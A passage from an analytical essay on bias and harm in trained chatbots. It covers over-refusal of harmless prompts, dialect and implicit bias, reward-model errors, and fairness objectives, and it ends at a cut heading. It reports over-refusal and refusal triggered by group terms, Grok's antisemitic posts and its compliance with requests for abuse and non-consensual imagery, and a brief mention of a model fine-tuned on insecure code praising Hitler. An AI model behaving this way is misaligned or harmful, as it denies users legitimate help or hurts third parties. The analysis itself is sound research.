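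| Model | Harmless, full data | Harmless, no group terms | Dangerous, full data | Dangerous, no group terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.74 | 23.18 | 61.24 | 49.18 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.00 | 17.17 | 44.24 | 39.34 |
| OPT 2.7B | 25.95 | 21.41 | 62.54 | 59.30 |

GPT-2 refused three fifths of the dangerous prompts but also a third of the harmless ones, which is a poor trade-off. Some of the replies counted as refusals expressed confusion rather than caution, because the auditors searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the models had also learned to use when they didn't understand a prompt.

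The models refused questions about some groups more often than others. The auditors took harmless questions about discrimination and changed only the group mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of them when the group was African American and 88% when it was Hispanic, but 30% for young people and 20% for older people. Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness half. Removing the prompts with group terms lowered refusals of harmless questions for almost every group, which suggests that the models had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of a harmful question. Toxicity classifiers make the same mistake with the word "gay".

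Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a downside of safety. They think researchers too often treat the trade-off as inevitable. They are right about cases like refusing to answer a harmless question about African Americans, which makes a model less helpful without protecting anyone. But any answer that fully satisfies a request for bomb instructions is dangerous, so better labels won't remove the trade-off there.

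They also argue against putting privacy, crime and prejudice under one label. They say a model that refuses every request containing the word "killing" is annoying at worst, while one that refuses every request mentioning a minority adds to existing inequality. This is an argument for treating these problems separately even within the training objective.

### Recent attempts to avoid the trade-off

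Better data may not be enough, because some training methods themselves encourage over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa used several methods to train base models from eight families on the same safety comparisons. Models trained with DPO or its variant SafeDPO resisted harmful requests best, but they also refused harmless requests more often and gave poorer answers. Those trained with another variant, IPO, seldom over-refused but became only a little safer. The SafeDPO models over-refused even though the method discards every pair in which both answers are unsafe, and such pairs were one of the main faults the auditors found in Anthropic's data.

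Part of the problem is that DPO's objective depends only on the gap between two answers' probabilities. Training can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which nobody has compared. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the preferred answers became less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO. Their own method, Suan, adds a term that pulls each answer's probability back towards its starting value. They report that Suan is nearly as safe as DPO, without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. However, they tuned Suan's settings but ran the other methods with published defaults, which gives Suan an advantage.

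Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, found a different fault in DPO. They measured how strongly a model associated each question with its preferred and rejected answers, then split 20,000 comparisons into a balanced half, where the two strengths were similar, and an unbalanced half, where they were far apart. Models fitted the unbalanced half more closely during training but learned less from it. A Mistral model trained on the balanced half did 4% better on XSTest and 1.28% better on a test of resistance to harmful requests. Models associated unsafe questions more strongly with the cautious answer, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that cautious answers are easier to learn than the more varied harmful ones. Bai and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2022 for chatbots that referred every unhappy user to a therapist.

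## Stereotypes that appear only across many answers

Nearly all the rewards described so far score one answer at a time. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 short stories about a doctor, and the doctor is a man in 95 of them. As with the nurse, a rater who reads one story at a time has nothing to object to, because the pattern is visible only across many stories.

Group disparity is a difference in a model's average behaviour towards otherwise identical cases that differ in a group attribute, such as race or gender. To measure it, a researcher turns each answer $y$ into a number $f(y)$ and subtracts one average from another:

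$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i^A) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i^B).$$

Here $y_i^A$ is the answer to case $i$ when the person belongs to group A, and $y_i^B$ is the answer to the same case with group B. Let $f$ be 1 if a model recommends an interview and 0 if it doesn't. If the model recommends interviews for 60 of 100 job applications under men's names and for 50 of the same 100 under women's names, $D$ is 0.10.

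In the doctor stories, the group appears in the answer instead of the question. The two averages are then the share of stories with a male doctor, 0.95, and the share with a female doctor, 0.05, so the difference is 0.90.

### What a score for each story can do

Let $p$ be the share of stories with a male doctor, and let $r_m$ and $r_w$ be the rewards for stories with male and female doctors. The average reward is $p\,r_m + (1-p)\,r_w$, which is linear in $p$. It is highest at $p = 1$ if $r_m > r_w$ and at $p = 0$ if $r_w > r_m$. If the two rewards are equal, every value of $p$ gives the same average, so the reward alone never favours an even split.

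The KL penalty changes this. The odds of a male doctor start at 19 to 1, and ideal preference training multiplies them by $e^{(r_m - r_w)/\beta}$. An even split requires that factor to be 1/19, which means

$$r_w - r_m = \beta \ln 19 \approx 2.94\beta.$$

When $\beta$ is 0.25, the gap in reward is 0.74 points. To produce that gap, raters would have to prefer the story with the woman in 68% of comparisons between equally good stories. 95 of the model's first 100 stories would then have to receive a lower reward, although nothing is wrong with them.

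The size of the gap depends on the starting model, so no single bonus for women works everywhere. The table gives the gap needed for an even split in each of four invented occupations, and the result of applying the doctors' gap to all four.

| Men at the start | Gap needed in favour of women | Men after applying the doctors' gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94β | 50% |
| 80% | 1.39β | 17% |
| 60% | 0.41β | 7% |
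| 10% | −2.20β | 0.6% |

A developer would have to measure the starting share for each kind of prompt, calculate a separate bonus for each, and repeat this whenever the starting model changed. The bonus also has to be very precise when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.02$, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an error of 0.05 points in the bonus multiplies the odds by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and turns an even split into 92 to 8. Scoring each answer separately can therefore produce balance in principle, but only if the developer first measures the shares across many answers.

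### Verdicts that depend on dialect

Stereotyped patterns are more serious when a model makes decisions about people than when it writes a run of stories about male doctors, which harms nobody directly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether models judge people by the dialect they write in. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. Because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, the researchers also repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, and the results were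 similar.

Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the words it favoured most were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the only cue was that a speaker used African-American English, the words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

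In a further test, the models decided hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African-American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African-American English users and 22.8% of the Standard American English users.

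Those are disparities of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points, and no single verdict could reveal either. Someone who ran independent trials and wanted an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 1,200 verdicts for each dialect. (Nobody should have a language model decide such cases anyway, and Hofmann and colleagues are careful not to recommend it.)

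Resnik relies on this study to claim that later training hides prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated how favourable each model's chosen adjectives were, from −2 to 2. For direct questions about African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For dialect, it changed from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not statistically significant. So human feedback widened the gap between the two measures by improving the answers to direct questions, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The data do not show that human feedback made the dialect prejudice worse.

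Larger models showed more dialect prejudice than smaller ones, even though they understood the dialect better. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and penalise open racism because they know about it, but do nothing about covert racism because they don't look for it. If that is right, the feedback never addressed dialect, so its failure to reduce dialect prejudice is little evidence of what feedback aimed at dialect could do.

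The newest of these models dates from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but more recent work still finds the effect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares having a model rate a single tweet with showing it both dialects together. The bias was larger when the model saw both. Telling the model which dialect a tweet was in also increased the bias, contrary to earlier work. This counts somewhat against the idea that models behave well whenever the sensitive subject is explicit, although naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race.

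### Models that pass the usual tests

Most bias tests ask about groups openly, and by 2024 the leading models did well on them. When a question gave too little information to decide between two groups, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, report this result and then show how much it misses. (The first author is the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai. Yuntao Bai led the work at Anthropic on helpful and harmless assistants.)

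Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories under time pressure and faster sorting indicates an easier pairing. A chatbot's response speed doesn't measure this, so they gave the chatbot a list of words and had it write one of two group labels after each. The score is the share of the first group's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. Zero means no association and 1 means complete separation.

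Asked to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy", GPT-4 used each label seven times. Five of the subjects labeled "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of those labeled "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The paper calls GPT-4 "250% more likely" to link science with boys, but it labeled five sciences "boy" and two "girl", which is 2.5 times as many, or 150% more. With the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

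The word list makes the problem easier to see because one answer contains 14 or 16 choices. A reader who saw only "physics–boy" would have no reason to object to it.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which role to give each. In one case, Julia and Ben, a married couple, were to lead one workshop on weddings and one on management, and GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues say that one such decision isn't clearly blameworthy. But over many decisions, an unbiased model should choose each arrangement about half the time.

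Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, both tests found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The bias was not always against the marginalised group, since the models favoured gay people. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-sorting prompts, so whatever caution they had learned did not extend to a task that looked harmless.

The way of asking mattered here too. GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers asked about one person at a time than when it had to divide science and humanities between a man and a woman. When asked about one person, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science and always agreed that a female student should study humanities. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback, which consists of comparisons, may have amplified biases that appear in comparisons, but they didn't test this.

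It is less clear how well the word lists predict decisions. For each extra point on the word-list score, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of 2.68. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second. The researchers had also matched the content of the decisions to the word lists. A hiring tool that reads real applications may behave differently.

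Later studies have extended the word-list test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when questioned explicitly, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", whatever the language of the prompt. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds some benefit from having a model reason before it answers, though the word "selectively" in the title suggests that this is not a general cure.

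A follow-up question may also help. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own responses, and it largely failed to detect the bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed a word list, was asked the title question, and immediately pointed out the bias in its associations. The models and the wording of the questions may both explain the different results. If the second result holds up, a model can have the information needed to recognise a stereotype but not use it unless prompted, which is close to what Resnik expects.

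### The same model before and after later training

Bai and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so they couldn't say which stage of training was responsible for the stereotypes. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B with the finished one. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched explicit and implicit forms. In the explicit form, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit form, they asked it to pair the words itself.

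On explicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with something negative fell from 49.6% in the pretrained model to 8.1% in the finished model. On implicit prompts, it rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an unbiased model would score 50%. Later training apparently reduced the explicit bias but strengthened the implicit one.

Sun and colleagues trace this to the double meaning of "black" and "white", which can refer to races or to colours. They propose that later training made the model more likely to read the words as colours when the context was ambiguous, which kept its learned caution about race from taking effect.

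To test this, they used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. They ran the word lists through the smaller Llama 3 8B and saved its activity at the words "black" and "white". They then inserted that activity into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Their score is the shift towards "colour" minus the shift towards "race". The finished model scored 0.188, while the pretrained model was almost neutral at −0.022. When the lists used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the finished model scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context made race obvious.

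This explanation fits the data but raises a doubt about what the 91.4% measures. If the finished model treats "black" as a colour, then pairing it with "guilty" or "revolver" may reflect the symbolism of colours, or the colour of revolvers. With names in the lists, the finished model gave the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time, below an even split. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for a user who sees "black" paired with "guilty", but it makes the 91.4% weaker evidence that later training made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

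The pretrained model is also an imperfect baseline. It has had little training in following instructions, and its score of 49.6% on the explicit prompts is about what random answers would produce. "Later training" covers everything after pretraining, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of training on sample answers from the effect of training on human preferences.

Whichever interpretation is correct, Sun and colleagues reduced the bias by making the 8B model more aware of race instead of less. In one experiment, they saved the model's internal activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" and used it to replace the activity at "black" and "white" in the word lists. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The model processes text in 32 steps called layers, and the replacement worked best in the early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18.

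In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. This lowered implicit bias to 42.4%, slightly below an even 50%. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when they changed only the early layers and to 0.5% when they changed all of them. But on a separate bias test, the share of questions the model failed to answer clearly rose from 0.7% to 3.7% when they changed only the early layers and to 16.8% when they changed all of them.

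Karvonen and Marks (2025) also edited internal representations, which reduced bias in hiring decisions. Hiring differs from the word lists because a name on an application often makes the person's race or gender fairly obvious. A model that discriminates there has probably already detected it, so more awareness of race would be an odd remedy. Both approaches have the practical advantage that a developer can change the model's internal activity without finding fault with any particular answer. Someone still has to choose which concept to edit and measure the disparity before and after.

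### Reward models and dialect

A reward model that is less accurate on some people's language will also convey their judgments to the chatbot less accurately. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for this difference in accuracy. It started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used published rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. A reward model is accurate if it scores the better answer higher.

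All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Mire and colleagues suggest that one reason is that preference data contains little of the dialect.

Some of the errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one reward model correctly preferred the refusal in the original version. In the version translated into African American Language, which differed only in small grammatical details, it preferred the answer that gave a PIN. Another reward model preferred a cautious answer to a request to interpret blood test results, but when the answers were in African American Language, it preferred an enthusiastic offer to help. A chatbot trained on such scores could end up less safe for speakers of one dialect than another, though Mire and colleagues didn't train any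 chatbots to test this.

One study tested whether reward models give lower scores to text in the African American dialect. When mainstream English texts were translated into the dialect, all 17 models scored the originals higher, often by a wide margin. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. The translations were not entirely natural either, and speakers of the dialect rated part of the translation method 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Awkward wording may therefore explain part of the translations' lower scores.

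This failure differs from the one in the doctor stories, where the pattern would be skewed even if every score were right. Here some individual scores are wrong, and they are wrong more often for one group. Better preference data could fix those scores without fixing the skew in the doctor stories.

### Training on pairs and batches

Those who blame the training objective can reasonably reply that developers don't have to score one answer at a time. Developers can also measure a disparity between groups across many answers, so training can reduce it.

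When the input includes the group attribute, the developer can train on matched pairs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* describes fine-tuning in which the model first scores a tweet in Standard American English on its own, and that score becomes the correct answer for both the tweet and its counterpart in African-American English. Training then reduces the difference between the two scores. The paper presents this as an effective way to reduce the bias. An ordinary loss can act on the disparity because each training example contains both versions.

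Matched pairs are no help with the doctor stories, because the request for a story mentions no group and there is nothing to swap. The developer can instead score a batch of stories together. Suppose the objective includes a penalty $\gamma(p-\tfrac12)^2$ for straying from an even split, the stories are otherwise equally good, and the usual KL penalty applies. The best share of men then satisfies

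$$\beta\left(\ln 19 - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = 2\gamma\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.25, a weight $\gamma$ of 1 reduces the share of men from 95% to 74%, and a weight of 7 reduces it to 55%. The share never reaches 50%, because the new penalty falls to zero at that point while the KL penalty still pulls towards the starting model. But the developer no longer needs to know the starting frequencies. The same penalty would raise the share of men in stories about nurses.

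In practice the developer doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it from the share of men in a batch of $n$ stories, $\hat p$. If the model writes each story independently, the average penalty is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right] = \gamma\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{4n}.$$

For a batch of one story, the term containing $p$ disappears, so the penalty is $\gamma/4$ whether the model always writes about men or divides its stories evenly. It therefore provides no training signal. With 20 stories, the term has 95% of its full strength. Single batches are still noisy, since a perfectly balanced model would write 13 or more stories about the same gender in about 26% of batches of 20.

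So a better objective can deal with stereotypes of this kind if it scores groups of answers. Developers also need to specify which stories belong in a batch, how to recognise the doctor's gender, and what share to aim for. A model can satisfy a careless choice in unwanted ways, and preventing each one requires counting something else. If the penalty only compared the number of men with the number of women, a model could avoid it by never giving a doctor a gender, much as the models in Finkley and colleagues' study called most animals "it". It could also make the numbers roughly equal but write the men as brilliant and the women as incompetent.

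There is some evidence that goals defined over many decisions reduce bias more than general appeals to fairness. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied biases that models form while making decisions. A model whose first hires from one group do well may keep hiring from that group, and so never learn how people from other groups would have performed. Telling the models to be fair changed little, but promising them a bonus for diverse hiring made them far less biased. The bonus was part of the task and didn't retrain the models, but it did give them an objective that depended on the whole set of hires. Because these biases form during the task, cleaner training text would do little to prevent them.

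### Why equal treatment is a disputed target

An even split between male and female doctors is easy to put into a formula, but it isn't obviously the right target. A developer could instead match the share of men among working doctors, either overall or in the country where the story takes place. That would reproduce any existing inequality in fiction, while an even split would depict an equality that may not exist.

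Two ideas of equality can conflict in decisions about people. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the required certificate. A model that interviews everyone with the certificate and no one else treats identical applications identically, so its group disparity, as defined above, is zero. But it interviews 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To equalise those rates, it would have to treat some equally qualified applicants differently by gender. Which approach is fairer depends partly on why fewer women have the certificate, and the applications don't contain that information.

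Wang and colleagues (2025) examine cases in which a model should treat groups differently. For example, a chatbot that gave men and women the same advice about cervical screening would be wrong for one group. A matched-pair test would count the correct advice as a disparity, and training on the pair would remove that advice. Bai and colleagues likewise don't necessarily want their test to find no associations at all, because a model that hadn't learned a stereotype couldn't recognise it in somebody else's writing.

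Dialect is a harder case because the people affected may not agree on what they want. When a prompt was in African American Language, every reward model in Mire and colleagues' tests favored an answer in mainstream English. Chatbots seem to behave the same way. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 received text by native speakers of ten varieties of English and overwhelmingly answered in Standard American English. This could be considered equal treatment because everyone gets the same dialect, or unequal treatment because only some people get answers in their own.

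Answering in the user's dialect isn't a safe default either. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They conclude that speakers of the dialect should have a say in whether chatbots use it, and note that those speakers differ among themselves.

Matched-pair training also involves a choice of this kind. A developer who uses the score for the Standard American English version of the tweet as the correct answer for both versions assumes that the model rates speakers of that dialect accurately. If it rates them too highly, training will teach it to rate everyone too highly. The disparity would be zero, but a model that rated every applicant as brilliant would be of little use to an employer.

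## Harmful content that users or operators ask for

Some people want harmful text, and a model causes harm by doing exactly what they ask. For example, a teenager might ask for a message that will humiliate a classmate. A cruel message satisfies the teenager but hurts the classmate, who never sees the conversation and can't rate the answer. By contrast, people who ask a chatbot for a story about a doctor don't usually want a stereotype.

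Supporters of separate treatment can build their strongest argument on cases like this:

1. Training on users' approval makes a model more likely to give the answer its user prefers.
2. Some users prefer answers that hurt somebody else.
3. The person hurt takes no part in the conversation, so that person's objections don't affect the score.
4. Therefore, a model that learned perfectly from users' approval would write abuse for users who wanted it.
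5. Developers shouldn't release a model that does this.
6. Therefore, they need a limit on the model's output that doesn't come from users' approval.

The formula for ideal preference training illustrates the third premise. Suppose the cruel message starts at a probability of 1%, β is 0.25, and the teenager scores it 1 point above a refusal. Training multiplies its odds by $e^4$, or about 55, which raises its probability to about 36%. The result would be the same whether the classmate scored the message 10 or 1,000 points below a refusal, because the formula doesn't include the classmate's score. A less accurate reward model that captured only half of the teenager's preference would raise the probability to just 7%. Measuring users' wishes more accurately therefore makes this problem worse, whereas it should help if the fault were a gap between what users want and what training rewards.

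The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because developers also learn from paid raters, who can imagine being the classmate and rate the message lower. But raters follow guidelines, and InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness to the user first. If a developer multiplies the classmate's 10 points by a weight above 0.1 and subtracts the result from the reward, the refusal scores higher. Somebody other than the classmate has to estimate the 10 points and choose the weight.

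Users' approval is not enough to limit harmful content. This doesn't mean the limit has to come from outside the training objective, since a harmlessness score or a written rule could provide it during training.

If the argument is right, preference training will also protect users better than it protects everyone else, because users can rate the responses that harm them. When Yuanbao insulted a user, for example, that user could give the response a thumbs-down.

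### Accidental and intentional harm

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023), in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, reach a similar division by asking who training can stop. They claim that it has "largely solved" the problem of models producing toxic text for unsuspecting users. A phrase like "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to get offensive stereotypes out of GPT-3, and in their view this unreliability, rather than any lack of ability, kept such models from the general public until ChatGPT. They give the credit to RLHF. (InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3 by default, so training that specifically rewarded harmlessness probably deserves more of the credit.)

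Some argue that safety training is pointless against determined adversaries. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety training from an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. Society therefore has to assume that models without safety training exist, and defend the places where people would use their output, such as social media.

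The teenager falls between these cases. Ordinary users who occasionally want to do harm rely on finished products and don't have the time or skill to modify a model. Training makes harm take more effort, and the company can add other barriers. Narayanan and colleagues liken this to content moderation, where a single failure usually does little damage. They think model training compares well with moderation because a trained model can recognise some harmful uses its developer never considered.

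They call it "silly" to hold a developer responsible when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting him. That is fair when the user is the victim, but much less convincing when the victim is a classmate who tricked nobody.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports their claim about unprompted toxicity. Yuanbao's insults show that such output still occurs, but they probably wouldn't have made international news if chatbots routinely insulted people. Ganiev (2026) reported on the Russian site Hi-News.ru that ChatGPT users were complaining that it swore in ordinary conversations, at about the time free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had not confirmed a cause, and swearing isn't necessarily abuse. Incidents like these can't show how often the problem occurs, because that would also require counting the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

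The claim is weaker for languages other than English. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that opposes antisemitism, found that the most widely used chatbots were all worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026). This suggests that safety training doesn't carry over fully between languages, although failing to reject a prejudice is different from volunteering one. If "toxic" includes stereotypes, the word-list tests show that much of the problem remains.

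In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, including in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before each conversation. The case doesn't fit the division between accident and intention, because it was an accident for users, but whoever changed the prompt on the operator's side presumably meant to change Grok's answers.

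### Grok in July 2025

X users can tag Grok in a thread, and it replies in public. On Friday 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over the weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's public system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

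An X account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. The account was fake and designed to cause outrage, according to Tufekci's *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* (2025). Grok responded with stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it later called itself MechaHitler, after a video-game villain. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it also made some Nazi references without any prompting.

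xAI published its explanation late that Friday. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update to the code behind Grok had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours. The company said it had run ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which ones matter. It blamed three lines, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They told Grok:

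- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok set aside its "core values" to be engaging, and made it reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

This explanation is plausible for Tuesday's posts, since a chatbot that matches the tone of a neo-Nazi thread will sound like a neo-Nazi. It can't explain what Grok wrote before the old instructions came back. Over the weekend, a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. The lines in the public prompt more likely caused that answer, and xAI did not include them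 among the three it blamed.

Pretraining alone doesn't explain the episode. Grok must have learned its antisemitic tropes from human text, and Tufekci is right that language models "are what they eat". But Grok had presumably learned from much the same text before the update, and NBC News found that it then answered a question about Jews in Hollywood by criticising "antisemitic myths". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* noted that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. If the model was the same on both occasions, something other than its training data made the difference.

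The same objection applies to blaming the reward. In a post that The Decoder quoted, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. An equally compliant Grok had earlier rejected the Hollywood myth, though such compliance does sound like a product of preference training. The new instructions explain why the posts began when they did. Web text provided the tropes, and preference training had made the model responsive enough for a few lines of instructions to have a large effect. Users who wanted antisemitic posts also helped produce them.

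Outsiders cannot verify xAI's claim that nothing else changed. Experts consulted by The American Prospect (2025) thought Musk was almost certainly retraining Grok on human feedback, changing its prompt, or both, to make it more right-wing. The magazine also cited research showing that training a model to write insecure computer code made it praise Hitler and tell users to kill themselves. If xAI had retrained Grok on, say, politically provocative answers, the problem could have been an ordinary fault in its training objective. A New York Times analysis, reported by The Decoder, suggests that prompts alone have limited effect. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

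The episode is also hard to place in Kenton and colleagues' categories of misspecification. A system prompt written after training fits only one of them, situations unlike those in training, and only if the operator's own instructions count as a situation the designer failed to foresee. Yet "keep it engaging" works much like a badly chosen goal. It doesn't reward anything, because no training takes place, but it gives the model a goal that leaves out the people it might hurt.

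### Later cases

A later Grok failure has a clearer cause. Grok 4, the next version, had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. It found the viral story about MechaHitler and gave that name as its own. Willison quotes xAI's account of the fault, which the company addressed by changing the prompt. This resembles the loop that Kenton and colleagues foresaw, except that the old output came back through a search engine rather than through training.

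A system can also produce harmful output by doing what its user asks. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said outright that those people had not consented. Although this example involves images rather than text, it is an especially clear case of the third-party argument, because Grok did what the user wanted even when the prompt said the victim had not consented.

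In March 2026 users discovered that Grok would write abuse if they asked it for "vulgar" comments. It produced racist posts about Islam and Hinduism and falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*). A request to be vulgar about the Glasgow club Rangers that included the words "don't hold back" had a similar result. According to Vibe 107.6, an X executive told British MPs that there had been "unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating. The executive's statement doesn't identify a cause, but the users' requests were obviously part of it.

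These cases complicate Narayanan and colleagues' account of casual adversaries. They are right that ordinary users seldom make much effort, but these requests required none. Training can deter casual users only if the developer has trained the model to refuse what they ask for. Grok may have had a partial block, since some requests for vulgar posts went unanswered.

### Gabriel's six targets

A defender of the objective view can reply that pleasing the user was the wrong goal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes six things a developer might align a system with. The table applies each to the teenager's request.

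| Target | The system does | Response to the teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | Writes the message |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means it to do | Writes it and makes sure it hurts |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Writes it if the teenager usually enjoys such messages |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | Writes it unless the wish rests on a mistake |
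| Interests | what is objectively best for the user | Refuses if sending it would be bad for the teenager |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society | Depends on whose values count |

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives reasons for expecting most of these results. Some preferences are malicious, and even a rational, well-informed person can want to hurt someone. He thinks a system that respected everyone's interests would be less likely to harm others. But acting in one person's interest can still be wrong, as when stealing would benefit the thief.

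He therefore prefers values, which can combine the user's wishes with limits on them. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they like unless they harm somebody else. A model with this goal would help the teenager with homework but refuse to write the message. Refusing would be what the right objective requires, so abuse written on request would be evidence that the model's objective was wrong.

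The reply works only if the target is society's values. If the target were the user's own values, the model would write the message for a teenager whose personal morality approved of humiliating people. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. The third-party argument is a good reason to consider other people as well, so someone who holds the objective view can accept the argument's premises and dispute only its conclusion.

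### A rescue or a definition

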